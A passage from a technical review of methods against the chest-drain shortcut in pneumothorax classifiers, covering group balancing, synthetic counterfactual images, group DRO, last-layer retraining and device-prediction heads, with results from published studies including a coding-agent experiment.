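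Weighting cannot help if one group is empty, because there are no images in it to weight. Suppose that no disease-free training image shows a drain. Every training image with a drain then also shows pneumothorax, however the developer weights the other three groups. The only way to break the link is to drop all images with drains. The network then cannot learn to associate drains with pneumothorax, but its training does not control how drains will affect its predictions later. That may be acceptable for software used only on patients without drains.

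Dropping images is riskier when a group looks empty only because its devices were not labelled. The NIH labels, for example, cover drains only in pneumothorax images. If a developer removes the images labelled as having drains, the unlabelled drains remain in the disease-free images. In the invented set, 40 disease-free images would then have a drain and no pneumothorax image would, so the network could learn to treat a drain as a sign of health.

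Even when the training images are perfectly balanced on whether a drain is present, finer details such as the drain's position can still act as clues. Doctors often place a drain higher in the chest to remove air and lower to remove fluid, so its position may predict pneumothorax among patients who have one. If treatment has re-expanded the lung but the image is still labelled as pneumothorax, the network may have little to learn from except such clues. Balancing cannot fix that label, so the developer has to correct it or exclude the image.

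### Measured results

Balancing was a strong baseline on general image benchmarks before researchers had tested it much on chest drains. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that subsampling or reweighting matched the best methods of the time, trained faster and needed no extra settings. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them. In the experiments of *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024), errors in the group labels worsened the performance of subsampling and weighting at a similar rate, but subsampling varied more from run to run.

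The clearest comparison for drains comes from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), which studies a different method and includes group-balanced training as a reference. A classifier trained on drain-confounded images had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, while the same kind of classifier trained on group-balanced images reached 56.0%. That is a large gain, but random guessing would score 50%.

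The coding-agent study by Zhao and colleagues tested balancing in combination with other changes. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a first version of the training code and then had up to 30 attempts to improve it, each with a 40-minute training run. It kept changes that improved the validation result.

In the earlier SIIM-ACR version of the experiment, the detector marked drains on 59.9% of pneumothorax training images and 10.2% of disease-free ones. The agent made three main changes to training:

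- It filled batches evenly from the four disease-device groups.
- It added a second output that predicts the drain, and trained the encoder to make that prediction fail. A later section explains this technique, called gradient reversal.
- It blended pairs of images and their labels (mixup) and replaced the labels 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values (label smoothing), both of which discourage overconfident scores.

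The network also had an extra output trained on the radiologists' outlines of each pneumothorax. The team compared the result with a baseline that had no explicit objective against the shortcut:

| Measure on SIIM-ACR test images | Baseline | Agent's final model |
|---|---|---|
| Median score, drain but no pneumothorax | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Share of false alarms on images with drains | 60% | 31% |
| Correlation of score with drain probability | 0.67 | 0.53 |
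| The same, after accounting for disease | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The last row is the most informative because it removes the part of the correlation that exists only because drains and pneumothorax occur together. Dependence on the drain fell by nearly half but remained substantial. The detector found drains in only about 10% of disease-free patients, but these patients still accounted for 31% of false alarms, about three times their share.

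The revised version of the study used NIH images instead, 86,524 for training and validation and 25,596 for testing. The same correlation fell further, from 0.53 to 0.07, which fits the drop in false alarms on images with drains described in the previous section.

It is harder to tell whether the change made the models worse at detecting pneumothorax. The write-up of the SIIM-ACR experiment gives no AUROC for either pneumothorax model, with or without drains, and reports only that scores for patients with pneumothorax stayed broadly high. The NIH sensitivities in the previous section describe only the final model, so they cannot show whether detection improved or worsened in either group.

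Neither version shows how much of the improvement came from balancing, because the agent combined it with gradient reversal and the other changes. A fair test would add or remove one change at a time. The drain labels are also a weakness, because the same detector produced them for training and testing. If the detector misses a certain kind of drain, training does not address that kind and the test does not count it. The 1,951 hand labels from Saab and colleagues would have allowed an independent check for SIIM-ACR.

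### Filling the rare groups with synthetic images

Weighting can increase the influence of 40 images, but it adds no new patients to the training set. Image generators can also fill a rare group. A counterfactual generator changes one attribute of a real radiograph and, ideally, leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Adding a counterfactual copy of every image to the invented set, with existing drains removed and drains inserted where there were none, would give 2,000 images. Exactly half of the pneumothorax images and half of the disease-free images would have a drain, and the prevalence would still be 20%.

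Xing and colleagues tested this kind of augmentation for detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), but their shortcut was the X-ray view, not a device. The view was either posteroanterior (PA), usually taken with the patient standing, or anteroposterior (AP), common for patients who cannot stand. They used the NIH images to build training sets in which the view predicted effusion to different degrees. In the most biased set, 81% of PA images and 0.6% of AP images had effusion, so the network had only 31 AP images with effusion to learn from.

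They then trained classifiers in four ways and measured how often the predicted diagnosis changed when a generator switched the view of a test image. For the most biased training set, they found:

| Training images | Predictions that change with the view | AUROC, real images | AUROC, view-switched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.593 | 0.703 | 0.531 |
| Rare groups upsampled | 0.468 | 0.734 | 0.581 |
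| Ordinary augmentation (crops, rotations and similar) | 0.655 | 0.714 | 0.528 |
| View-switched copies added | 0.115 | 0.712 | 0.683 |

The synthetic copies removed most of the dependence on the view without lowering AUROC on real images. Upsampling removed much less of it, which is unsurprising because one of the groups it repeats has only 31 different images.

The change rate somewhat exaggerates how badly upsampling did. It counts predictions that cross a fixed threshold of 0.5, and upsampling makes effusion more common in training, which moves more scores towards that threshold. This could explain the otherwise odd rise in the change rate from 0.070 to 0.214 with upsampling in the least biased set. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and on the view-switched images it is still clearly higher with the synthetic copies than with upsampling.

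However, those images are also synthetic, so a classifier might do well on them because it has become used to the generator's style. To reduce this risk, Xing and colleagues used one version of their generator for training and another for testing. Both versions adapt a pretrained model in similar ways, though, and may leave similar traces, so real misaligned images would be a stronger test.

Devices are harder to edit than the view. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, developed a generator that confines its changes to a small region, so it can add or remove a pacemaker and leave the rest of the image mostly intact. They used it to measure how much classifiers depend on such features. Xing and colleagues also edited support devices in BRAX images, and a device classifier's output matched the intended edit in 73%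 of cases. Some of the mismatches may be classifier errors. But if 27% of the drain edits in the invented set failed, the odds ratio between drain and disease would fall from 57 to about 2, not to 1.

Editing a device can also change the signs of disease in the image. After the device edits in BRAX, a separate classifier's effusion prediction matched the original label in only 77% of images, though this figure too includes the classifier's errors. The risk is greater for pneumothorax, because the drain often lies in or beside the air it drains. If the generator erases a faint pleural line along with the tube, the edited image keeps its pneumothorax label but no longer shows a pneumothorax. A radiologist would need to check a sample of the edited images before anyone trained a model on them.

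## Training for the worst group and retraining the last layer

Balancing sets the weight of each disease-device group before training starts, using only the group's size. But the smallest group is not always the one on which a network does worst. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training, according to the network's current loss on each group. Another method, which needs less computation, keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the last layer. Researchers have tested both methods extensively on photographs of birds and faces, but much less on chest radiographs.

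### How group DRO works

Instead of the average loss over all images, group DRO minimises the largest of the four group losses L₁ to L₄, where L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the training procedure that later studies adopted. It keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the four weights adding up to 1. In a simplified form, it repeats three steps:

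1. Compute each group's average loss on the current batch of images.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(ηL_g), where η is a step size, then divide all four weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Update the network to reduce the weighted loss q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + q₃L₃ + q₄L₄.

Suppose that a partly trained network relies on drains, so its loss is low on the aligned groups and high on the misaligned ones. With equal starting weights and a step size of 1, one update of the weights gives:

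| Group | Old weight | Loss | e^loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 0.25 | 1.20 | 3.32 | 0.42 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 0.25 | 0.90 | 2.46 | 0.31 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.13 |

The two misaligned groups now have 73% of the weight, up from half. If the losses stayed the same for four more updates, pneumothorax without a drain would have 81% on its own. Real step sizes are much smaller, so the weights change gradually. As the network improves on one group, weight moves to whichever group is then worst.

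Sagawa and colleagues found this gradual updating more stable than an earlier algorithm that picked the worst group at each step. It adds less than 5% to the running time for the same number of passes through the data. Small groups make the loss estimates noisy. In the invented training set, a random batch of 32 images has a 27% chance of containing no disease-free image with a drain. Drawing each batch evenly from the four groups avoids this.

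Sagawa and colleagues proved that for simple models with a convex loss, some set of fixed weights gives the same result as group DRO. They also showed that this can fail for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as running group DRO.

### When one group is harder than the others

In the toy model from earlier, group DRO and equal group weights give the same result. The disease is equally visible with and without a drain, so the worst-group loss is lowest when the drain bonus is zero and all four losses are equal.

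The two methods differ when one group is harder to classify. If untreated pneumothoraces are harder to see, for instance, group DRO gives them more than a quarter of the weight. That suits a developer who mainly wants to detect pneumothorax in patients without drains. It is less suited to making the score ignore drains, because the objective depends only on the worst group. A drain can still affect the score as long as both groups with drains have a lower loss than the hardest group.

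A group can also have a high loss because its labels are wrong. In the small check of ChestX-ray14 labels that Oakden-Rayner reprinted, only 60% of the pneumothorax labels on images without a drain were correct. Suppose the same is true of the invented set, so 20 of the 50 images labelled "pneumothorax, no drain" show healthy lungs. Suppose also that all other labels are correct and the network can detect every real pneumothorax. It cannot tell the 20 mislabelled images from the 760 correctly labelled healthy ones without a drain, so the loss is lowest when they all get the same score. Under standard training that score is 0.03. With equal group weights it is 0.29, and with group DRO it is 0.35, because the mislabelled group ends up with 57% of the total weight. The extra weight cannot help, because the network has nothing left to learn from that group. A developer should therefore check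 the disease labels in the worst group before using group DRO.

### Why small groups need strong regularisation

Group DRO fails when the network memorises its training images, which also makes fixed weights less effective. Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, the network has already minimised both the average and worst-group loss, even if it fails on new images from the rare groups.

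Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this on two image datasets that later became standard tests. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background usually matches the type of bird. It has 4,795 training images, only 56 of which show a waterbird on land. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images:

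| Training settings | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to the end | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, both methods fitted at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, and group DRO brought no improvement on CelebA. The team then tried to stop the network from memorising, either by penalising large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual or by ending training early.

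Either change made group DRO far more effective but made standard training worse. A restricted network cannot fit every image, and standard training concentrates the errors in small groups because errors there hardly affect the average. Group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by roughly one to three percentage points.

Even with a strong penalty, small groups overfit more than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a setting to tune. With C = 2 in the invented set, this adds 0.32 to the loss of the 40 disease-free images with drains but only 0.07 to that of the 760 without, so the smaller group gets more weight. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. If C is too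 large, the model does better on the small groups but worse on the large ones.

Group DRO's advantage over balancing is smaller than it appears in the table. When the team tuned the penalty and stopping time for each method, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 88.0% and 83.3% for drawing images evenly from the groups. Given these results and those of Idrissi and colleagues, balancing is the simpler method to try first for a developer who already has drain labels.

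### Uncertain drain labels

Group DRO normally needs a drain label for every training image, and for most images that label would have to come from a detector. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) adapts the method to uncertain labels. An image with a 70% chance of showing a drain would count as 0.7 of an image in the group with drains and 0.3 in the group without.

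They trained their group detector on the validation images alone. Worst-group accuracy was 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 88.7% for ordinary group DRO, which used a correct group label for every training image. These differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, so the method did about as well as group DRO with far fewer group labels.

It depends on the detector's probabilities being realistic, which is a problem for detectors trained only on images with pneumothorax. In the invented set, 75% of the pneumothorax images show a drain, against 5% of the disease-free images. A detector trained at the higher rate will overestimate the chance of a drain in disease-free patients. If it gives a disease-free image a probability of 0.9, the correct figure is about 0.14, assuming that drains look the same in both groups. The developer can correct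 for this, but must first estimate how common drains are in disease-free patients.

### Guessing the groups without drain labels

Some methods try to find the rare groups without drain labels on the training images. In Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer briefly trains a first network and lists the training images it misclassifies. The developer then trains a second network on all the images, with extra weight on the listed ones.

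This works well if the first network detects only drains. In the invented set, that network would get exactly the 90 misaligned images wrong. Multiplying their weight by 7.5 would reduce the odds ratio between drain and disease from 57 to 1. Multiplying it by 20 would reduce the odds ratio to 0.14, and a drain would then count as evidence against pneumothorax.

The list of errors can also contain the wrong images:

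- **Mislabelled or unclear images.** If the first network has learned something about the disease, many of its errors will be images with wrong labels or very faint signs. The second network then puts the most weight on the least reliable labels.
- **Every pneumothorax image.** Suppose that 5% of the training images show pneumothorax, as in ChestX-ray14, and that drains are as common in each class as in the invented set. Only 44% of images with a drain then show pneumothorax, so a network that detects only drains never gives a score above 0.5. At that threshold, it misses every pneumothorax, with or without a drain. Giving all of these images the same extra weight only balances the disease classes and leaves the odds ratio at 57.
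- **Too few images.** If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the misaligned images and makes few errors on them.

The developer therefore still needs some images with group labels to choose the weight and the length of the first training run. Ghosal and Li reprint results for Just Train Twice with different numbers of labelled validation images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with all the validation labels and 76.0% with 5% of them. On CelebA, which has many more validation images, the same reduction did not lower it.

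GEORGE, introduced by Sohoni and colleagues in 2020, estimates the groups from the network's features. The developer trains a standard network, sorts the images of each class into clusters with similar features, and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. Clustering by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues largely separated pneumothorax images with drains from those without, which suggests that this approach can partly work.

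Drains are much rarer in disease-free images than in pneumothorax images, so the disease-free images with drains may not form their own cluster. If the clustering perfectly separates the invented set's pneumothorax images by whether they show a drain, but doesn't separate its disease-free images at all, weighting the three resulting groups equally reduces the odds ratio only from 57 to 19. The clusters could also reflect something else, such as the patient's position or the X-ray machine, and group DRO would then protect against the wrong difference.

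Delzer and Bender (2026) found this problem with a related technique, which clusters heatmaps instead of features, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They wanted to separate tissue images by hospital, but the clusters separated images with a black bar from those without one. On celebrity photographs, the clusters often grouped people by background colour instead of sex. The technique was consistently accurate only on synthetic images of coloured squares.

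### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on drains may still have learned to detect the pleural line. The last layer might give too much weight to features that respond to drains and too little to those that respond to the disease. If so, changing the last layer would be enough to correct the problem.

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this idea into a method called deep feature reweighting in 2022. The developer trains a network in the standard way, freezes its encoder, and computes features for images held out of training. The developer then draws an equal number of these images from each disease-device group and fits a new last layer to their features by logistic regression. The developer repeats the draw and fit ten times and averages the weights to make the result more stable. The method needs drain labels only for the held-out images, and the fitting is quick.

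The images used to retrain the last layer must be new to the network. Delzer and Bender wanted every method in their comparison to use the same data, so they retrained the last layer on images from the original training set. In most cases the network already classified all of these images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed.

The held-out set must also contain enough images from the rarest group. If the developer of the invented set holds out a quarter of it, that part contains only 10 disease-free images with drains, so balancing the four groups leaves 40 images. DenseNet-121, a network often used for radiographs, produces 1,024 features per image, enough for a linear classifier to fit 40 images perfectly using patterns that occur by chance. The regression therefore needs a strong penalty on its weights. Repeating the draw helps only partly, because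 every draw contains the same 10 images from the smallest group.

Retraining the last layer is also limited because a single feature can respond to both the disease and the shortcut, and a linear layer cannot separate the two responses. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) looked for such features in a network that distinguishes malignant from benign skin lesions. In the training data, 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Some features that the retrained last layer relied on responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one.

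The accuracies in the same study also need careful reading:

| Group | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose by 21 percentage points, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by 17. The average of the two rose only from 79% to 82%. Most of the gain on malignant lesions without a patch therefore looks like a shift towards calling lesions malignant. This shift is expected, because 12% of the training images were malignant but half of the refitting images were.

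None of the original malignant images had a patch, so the team pasted patches onto malignant images for both refitting and testing. The high accuracy on images with patches could also come from the new last layer learning to tell pasted patches from real ones. The same could happen if a developer filled out a rare group of radiographs by artificially inserting drains.

### What group DRO changes in the network

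Izmailov and colleagues used deep feature reweighting to test whether group DRO improves a network's encoder or its last layer. If group DRO produces a better encoder, its networks should still outperform the others after the last layer of every network is refitted. If it mainly improves the last layer, refitting should remove the difference.

The difference largely disappeared. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the two photograph datasets. For NIH ChestX-ray14, it gives the lower of the two AUROCs for pneumothorax with and without drains. Each cell shows the result before and after refitting.

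| First training | Waterbirds | CelebA | NIH ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69% → 91% | 44% → 89% | 0.688 → 0.716 |
| Balanced by class | 65% → 90% | 46% → 88% | 0.713 → 0.725 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 91% → 90% | 91% → 91% | not run |

The team found a similar pattern on satellite images and two text datasets. After refitting, none of the specialised methods beat standard training by more than one or two percentage points. The best group DRO networks gained little or nothing from refitting, which suggests that their last layers were already close to the best possible.

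Refitting also helped networks that had trained too long. Without early stopping, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 66% on CelebA, and refitting raised it to 90%. The encoder had evidently kept the information about hair colour, while the last layer had come to rely on the wrong features.

These results made refitting an attractive first choice for such datasets, because it needs far fewer group labels and much less computation than group DRO. The encoder still matters. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of network and pretraining data greatly affected the quality of the features. If an encoder never learned to detect a faint pleural line, a new last layer cannot add that ability.

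Both methods become unreliable when the rare groups are very small. Delzer and Bender tested them on five image collections: synthetic squares, two sets of celebrity photographs, tissue slides and ovarian follicles. None contained radiographs. Most of their training sets had only eight images in each rare group, plus two for validation. They started group DRO from networks that already relied on the shortcut, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training.

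Group DRO achieved higher average accuracy over the four groups than refitting on five of the nine training sets. Refitting did better on the follicle images, where it had 93 images per group and raised the average from 72.5% to 82.7%, compared with 79.2% for group DRO.

If a group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing the best version of a model is largely luck. On one face task, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the correct group labels and 40.8% with labels guessed by clustering. Only 20% of the guessed labels were right in one of the rare groups, so the higher accuracy is unlikely to mean that guessing the labels improved the method.

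### Evidence from radiographs

There is little evidence for using group DRO against support-device shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues used photographs and text, and Delzer and Bender had no radiographs. Izmailov and colleagues had radiographs but could not run group DRO on them because the NIH training images had no drain labels.

Their NIH result for refitting is weak evidence about whether the method can remove the drain shortcut. They had no labelled disease-free images with drains, so they could not balance the four groups, and they found that fitting the last layer on all the validation images without balancing worked best. This refitting did little to penalise use of the drain.

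Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the original last layer may already have weighted the features well for this task, which would explain why refitting helped so little. The incorrect labels on images without drains may also have limited the gain. A fair test would need held-out images from all four groups.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, did include a support device, the pacemaker. Like deep feature reweighting, their method freezes the encoder and refits the last layer. But deep feature reweighting trains the encoder on biased data and the last layer on balanced data, while Jabbour and colleagues used the biased data only for the last layer. They first trained the encoder on a different disease, pneumonia, using data in which the shortcut did not predict pneumonia. This is meant to keep the encoder from learning the shortcut, so that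 the last layer cannot use it. The method requires no device labels if a suitable second disease is available.

The team used radiographs of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital. To create an extreme shortcut, they selected training sets in which every patient with heart failure had a certain attribute and no other patient did. The attributes were age over 63, sex, obesity, race and having a pacemaker. The 111 test patients had no such link. For the pacemaker set, the results were:

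| Training | AUROC for heart failure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, after pretraining on everyday photographs | 0.55 | 0.42–0.67 |
| All layers, after further pretraining on two large radiograph datasets | 0.81 | 0.70–0.89 |
| Last layer only, after the same pretraining on radiographs | 0.82 | 0.73–0.90 |
| Last layer only, after radiographs and then pneumonia | 0.86 | 0.78–0.92 |

Pretraining on radiographs, rather than freezing the encoder, accounted for most of the rise in AUROC from 0.55 to 0.86. Pretraining alone raised it to 0.81, even though all layers were then trained on the biased data.

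The low starting value of 0.55 probably doesn't reflect a pacemaker shortcut either. A network trained on a similar set without the link did no better (p = 0.70). The biased set had 757 training examples, only about 5% of them with heart failure, which is very little data for training a whole network. A separate network could recognise pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.97, so the shortcut was available. But too few test patients had pacemakers for the team to measure whether the heart-failure scores depended on them.

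The results for age are more informative. Freezing the encoder after training on pneumonia raised the AUROC for heart failure from 0.66 to 0.84. The heart-failure score also became a worse predictor of whether a patient was over 63 (AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73). The network still depended on age to some extent, since a score unrelated to age would give about 0.5.

Applying this method to drains would require a second disease that occurs equally often with and without them. In an experiment with an artificial shortcut, Jabbour and colleagues found that most of the benefit disappeared when the shortcut also strongly predicted pneumonia. Many diseases of intensive-care patients are associated with tubes and lines, so a suitable second disease may be hard to find. The radiograph pretraining can also teach the encoder about devices directly, since the team's pretraining labels included "support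 devices".

Some direct comparisons on drains exist for the other methods. Saab and colleagues scored Just Train Twice and GEORGE, and Kina and Petersen included reweighting in their benchmark; later sections give those results. For group DRO, it would be useful to label drains on a few thousand SIIM-ACR training images and have an expert check the disease-free images that appear to show one. Developers could then use the 1,000 test images that already have hand labels to compare group DRO with balancing and refitting.

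## Adding device-prediction heads

Balancing and group DRO use drain labels to decide how much each image counts. Another option is to train the network to predict both pneumothorax and the drain, with a separate score for each. Many radiology products already work this way because they report dozens of findings at once. The training loss gives little reason to expect the extra labels to prevent the drain shortcut, although the developers of one product credit them with doing so.

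### One encoder, two heads

The network has a single encoder, whose features go to a disease head and a device head. Training minimises the sum of their losses:

L = L_disease + λ L_device,

where λ sets how much the second term counts. With λ = 0, this is standard training. Images without a drain label can simply be left out of the second term, so the method works even if only part of the training set has drain labels. After training, the developer can discard the device head or show its output to users.

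A device-prediction head is meant to make the network learn drains and pneumothorax as two separate findings. Seah and colleagues attribute the shortcut partly to datasets without a separate label for drains. A device head might also help untangle features that respond to both the shortcut and the disease, like those Le and colleagues found in their skin-lesion network. If one feature responds only to drains, it is easier to correct for the drain afterwards, for instance by refitting the last layer. This benefit is plausible but untested for drains.

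Adding a device-prediction head could strengthen the shortcut, because the device loss trains the encoder to make drains easier to detect from its features, and the disease head uses the same features. The loss does not penalize the disease head for relying on drain information.

### Why the drain remains useful

L_device does not depend on the disease head's weights, so changing λ does not directly change which weights are best for that head. Suppose the encoder passes on the evidence from the lungs and whether a drain is present, and that these are independent among patients with the same disease status. For the invented training set, the drain bonus that minimizes the disease loss is then log 57, or about 4.0, the same as under standard training, for any value of λ.

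The device head can strengthen the shortcut. Suppose standard training produces a drain feature that responds to 80% of images with a drain and 5% of images without one. The odds ratio between this feature and pneumothorax is about 16, so the best log-odds bonus is 2.8. If the device head makes the feature perfect, the best bonus rises to 4.0.

The drain label adds less information when the training set is more strongly confounded. In the invented set, the drain and pneumothorax labels agree on 910 of 1,000 images. If every pneumothorax image showed a drain and no other image did, both heads would train on identical labels.

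Adding a device head leaves the model with an incentive to predict disease from drains. Balancing the disease loss removes that incentive, even if the encoder detects drains perfectly. The next section covers heads that instead train the encoder to make drains harder to detect from its features.

This reasoning applies to the lowest possible loss, which real training rarely reaches. A second loss could still change which features the encoder learns first, so its effect has to be measured.

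### A test with a second disease

Jabbour and colleagues ran an experiment close to the comparison needed, although their second head predicted pneumonia instead of a device. They trained networks to detect heart failure on images treated with a smoothing filter, whose strength matched the label perfectly in the training data but not in the test data. A network that relied on the filter would therefore do badly on the test data. Because the filter did not predict pneumonia, the second head was meant to make the network favour features useful for both diseases.

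The team made three versions of the shortcut, which differed in how easily a network could detect the filter. The table gives AUROC for heart failure:

| AUROC for detecting the filter | Heart-failure head only | Heart-failure and pneumonia heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

A network trained without the shortcut reached 0.82. The second head made no difference for the easiest shortcut, which reduced performance the most. The 0.05 gain in the middle row is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, about ±0.09. The one-headed networks were also pretrained on two large radiograph datasets, and Jabbour and colleagues do not state whether the two-headed networks were.

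A drain head would probably do no better than the pneumonia head. The pneumonia head at least trained the encoder to learn features unrelated to the shortcut, whereas a drain head would train it to learn the shortcut itself.

### A commercial model with 124 findings

The best-known result in favour of device labels comes from a study by Seah and colleagues of Annalise CXR, a commercial product that reports 124 findings, including chest drains. The product's maker, Annalise.ai, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors were employees of the company or on secondment there. One of the other two, Oakden-Rayner, had pointed out the drain problem in 2017.

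The test set had 2,557 radiograph studies, some with several images, from an Australian radiology company and MIMIC-CXR. Three thoracic radiologists labelled each study, with access to the patient's earlier and later images and any CT reports. They distinguished simple pneumothorax from tension pneumothorax, in which the structures in the middle of the chest shift away from the collapsed lung.

| | Cases, all studies | AUROC, all studies | Cases, no drain | AUROC, no drain |
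|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pneumothorax | 166 | 0.981 | 65 | 0.986 |
| Tension pneumothorax | 49 | 0.997 | 39 | 0.998 |

The model did no worse on images without drains. For simple pneumothorax, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 lower to 0.011 higher, well within the 0.05 margin the team considered clinically important. This is good evidence that the model can find untreated pneumothorax.

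It is much weaker evidence that the score ignores drains. The team removed every study with a drain before calculating the no-drain figures, so these are within-stratum AUROCs, which would be the same even if the score added a constant bonus for drains. The case counts imply that at least 169 studies showed a drain but no pneumothorax, enough for a useful misaligned AUROC, but the team did not report one.

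The overall AUROC reveals little about the misaligned AUROC, because only about 3% of its pairs are misaligned. If the model ranked patients with drains among themselves as well as it ranked those without drains, its overall AUROC of 0.981 would be compatible with a misaligned AUROC as low as about 0.55, but also with no drain effect at all.

### Extra labels, better labels or more data

The drain label may have contributed little even to the strong result for patients without drains, because the product differs from earlier research models in at least two other ways.

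One difference is the quality of the disease labels. According to the company's December 2021 submission to the US Food and Drug Administration, reproduced on Innolitics' website, at least three radiologists labelled each training case for pneumothorax. In ChestX-ray14, label errors alone may limit the AUROC without drains to about 0.80, as explained earlier. Careful labelling could therefore account for much of the difference between 0.986 and the 0.77 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found without drains.

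The other is the amount and variety of data. *Effect of a comprehensive deep learning model* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports training the model on 821,681 images from five datasets in Australia, Europe and the United States. Size alone seems an unlikely explanation, since Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues narrowed the gap only slightly with six times as many images. But a large and varied collection probably contains many more untreated pneumothoraces, and the link between drains and disease may be weaker in it.

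Seah and colleagues provide one piece of evidence that the extra labels help. They also tested the model on patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright. AUROC for simple pneumothorax fell most in the patients who were not upright, to 0.968, and position was the only one of these features that the model had not learned to report. However, they note that a pneumothorax is also harder to see in these patients, so AUROC would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

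Training on many findings is not enough to prevent the shortcut. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested CheXNet, a research network that reports 14 findings but not tubes. CheXNet performed poorly on pneumothoraces without chest tubes and notably better as the share with tubes rose. This is consistent with the idea that the tube label matters, but the error-prone ChestX-ray14 labels used to train CheXNet may also have contributed.

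The company's submission reports an AUROC of 0.979 for pneumothorax on 949 patients from four US hospital networks that had supplied no earlier data. The model therefore also performed well overall at new hospitals, but the submission does not separate results for patients with and without drains.

*Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same company, used the same test set to measure how well a newer version of the product detects breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central venous lines. AUROC was above 0.99 for detecting each type and 0.86 to 0.91 for judging whether a device was in the right place. The study did not cover chest drains or test whether devices affected the disease scores. It confirms that training a network with device labels can make devices very easy for it to detect, which is the premise of the argument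 against device heads.

Tang and colleagues also found a hint that one device can interfere with assessing another. They reviewed ten poorly placed breathing tubes that the model had failed to flag, and all ten patients also had a feeding tube or an endoscope in the oesophagus. But patients on ventilators often have feeding tubes. If 80% of the patients with breathing tubes also had a feeding tube, all ten would have one about 11% of the time by chance.

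### A separate network for tubes

A developer can also train a second network to detect tubes, so that the tube labels don't affect the pneumothorax network. Graf, Sitek and colleagues at IBM did this in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020). Their system first finds the lungs, then combines three pneumothorax models. One classifies an image cropped to the lungs, one classifies four patches from the top and bottom of each lung, and one outlines the pneumothorax. A later section covers training with such outlines.

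The test set had 1,962 images, with 156 pneumothoraces with a tube and 39 without. AUROC was:

| Model | With tube | Without tube |
|---|---|---|
| CheXNet, for comparison | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| Image cropped to the lungs | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Four patches | 0.946 | 0.878 |
| Outline of the pneumothorax | 0.919 | 0.927 |
| All three combined | 0.960 | 0.948 |

The overall AUROCs in the study match a weighted average of the two columns, so both columns seem to use the same disease-free images. If few of those images contain tubes, a model that scored images with tubes higher would raise only the first column. The equal figures for the cropped images are therefore better evidence against this shortcut than the within-stratum figures for Annalise CXR. But treated pneumothoraces may be harder to see, which could cancel out the effect of the shortcut. With only 39 cases, the true gap could also be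 about 0.06 in either direction, by the usual approximation.

These results show that a small gap is possible without a device head on the pneumothorax network, but the cause is unclear because Graf and colleagues changed the data, labels and network design together. For the classifiers, they used 25,173 private images and checked by hand how sentences from the radiology reports were converted into labels.

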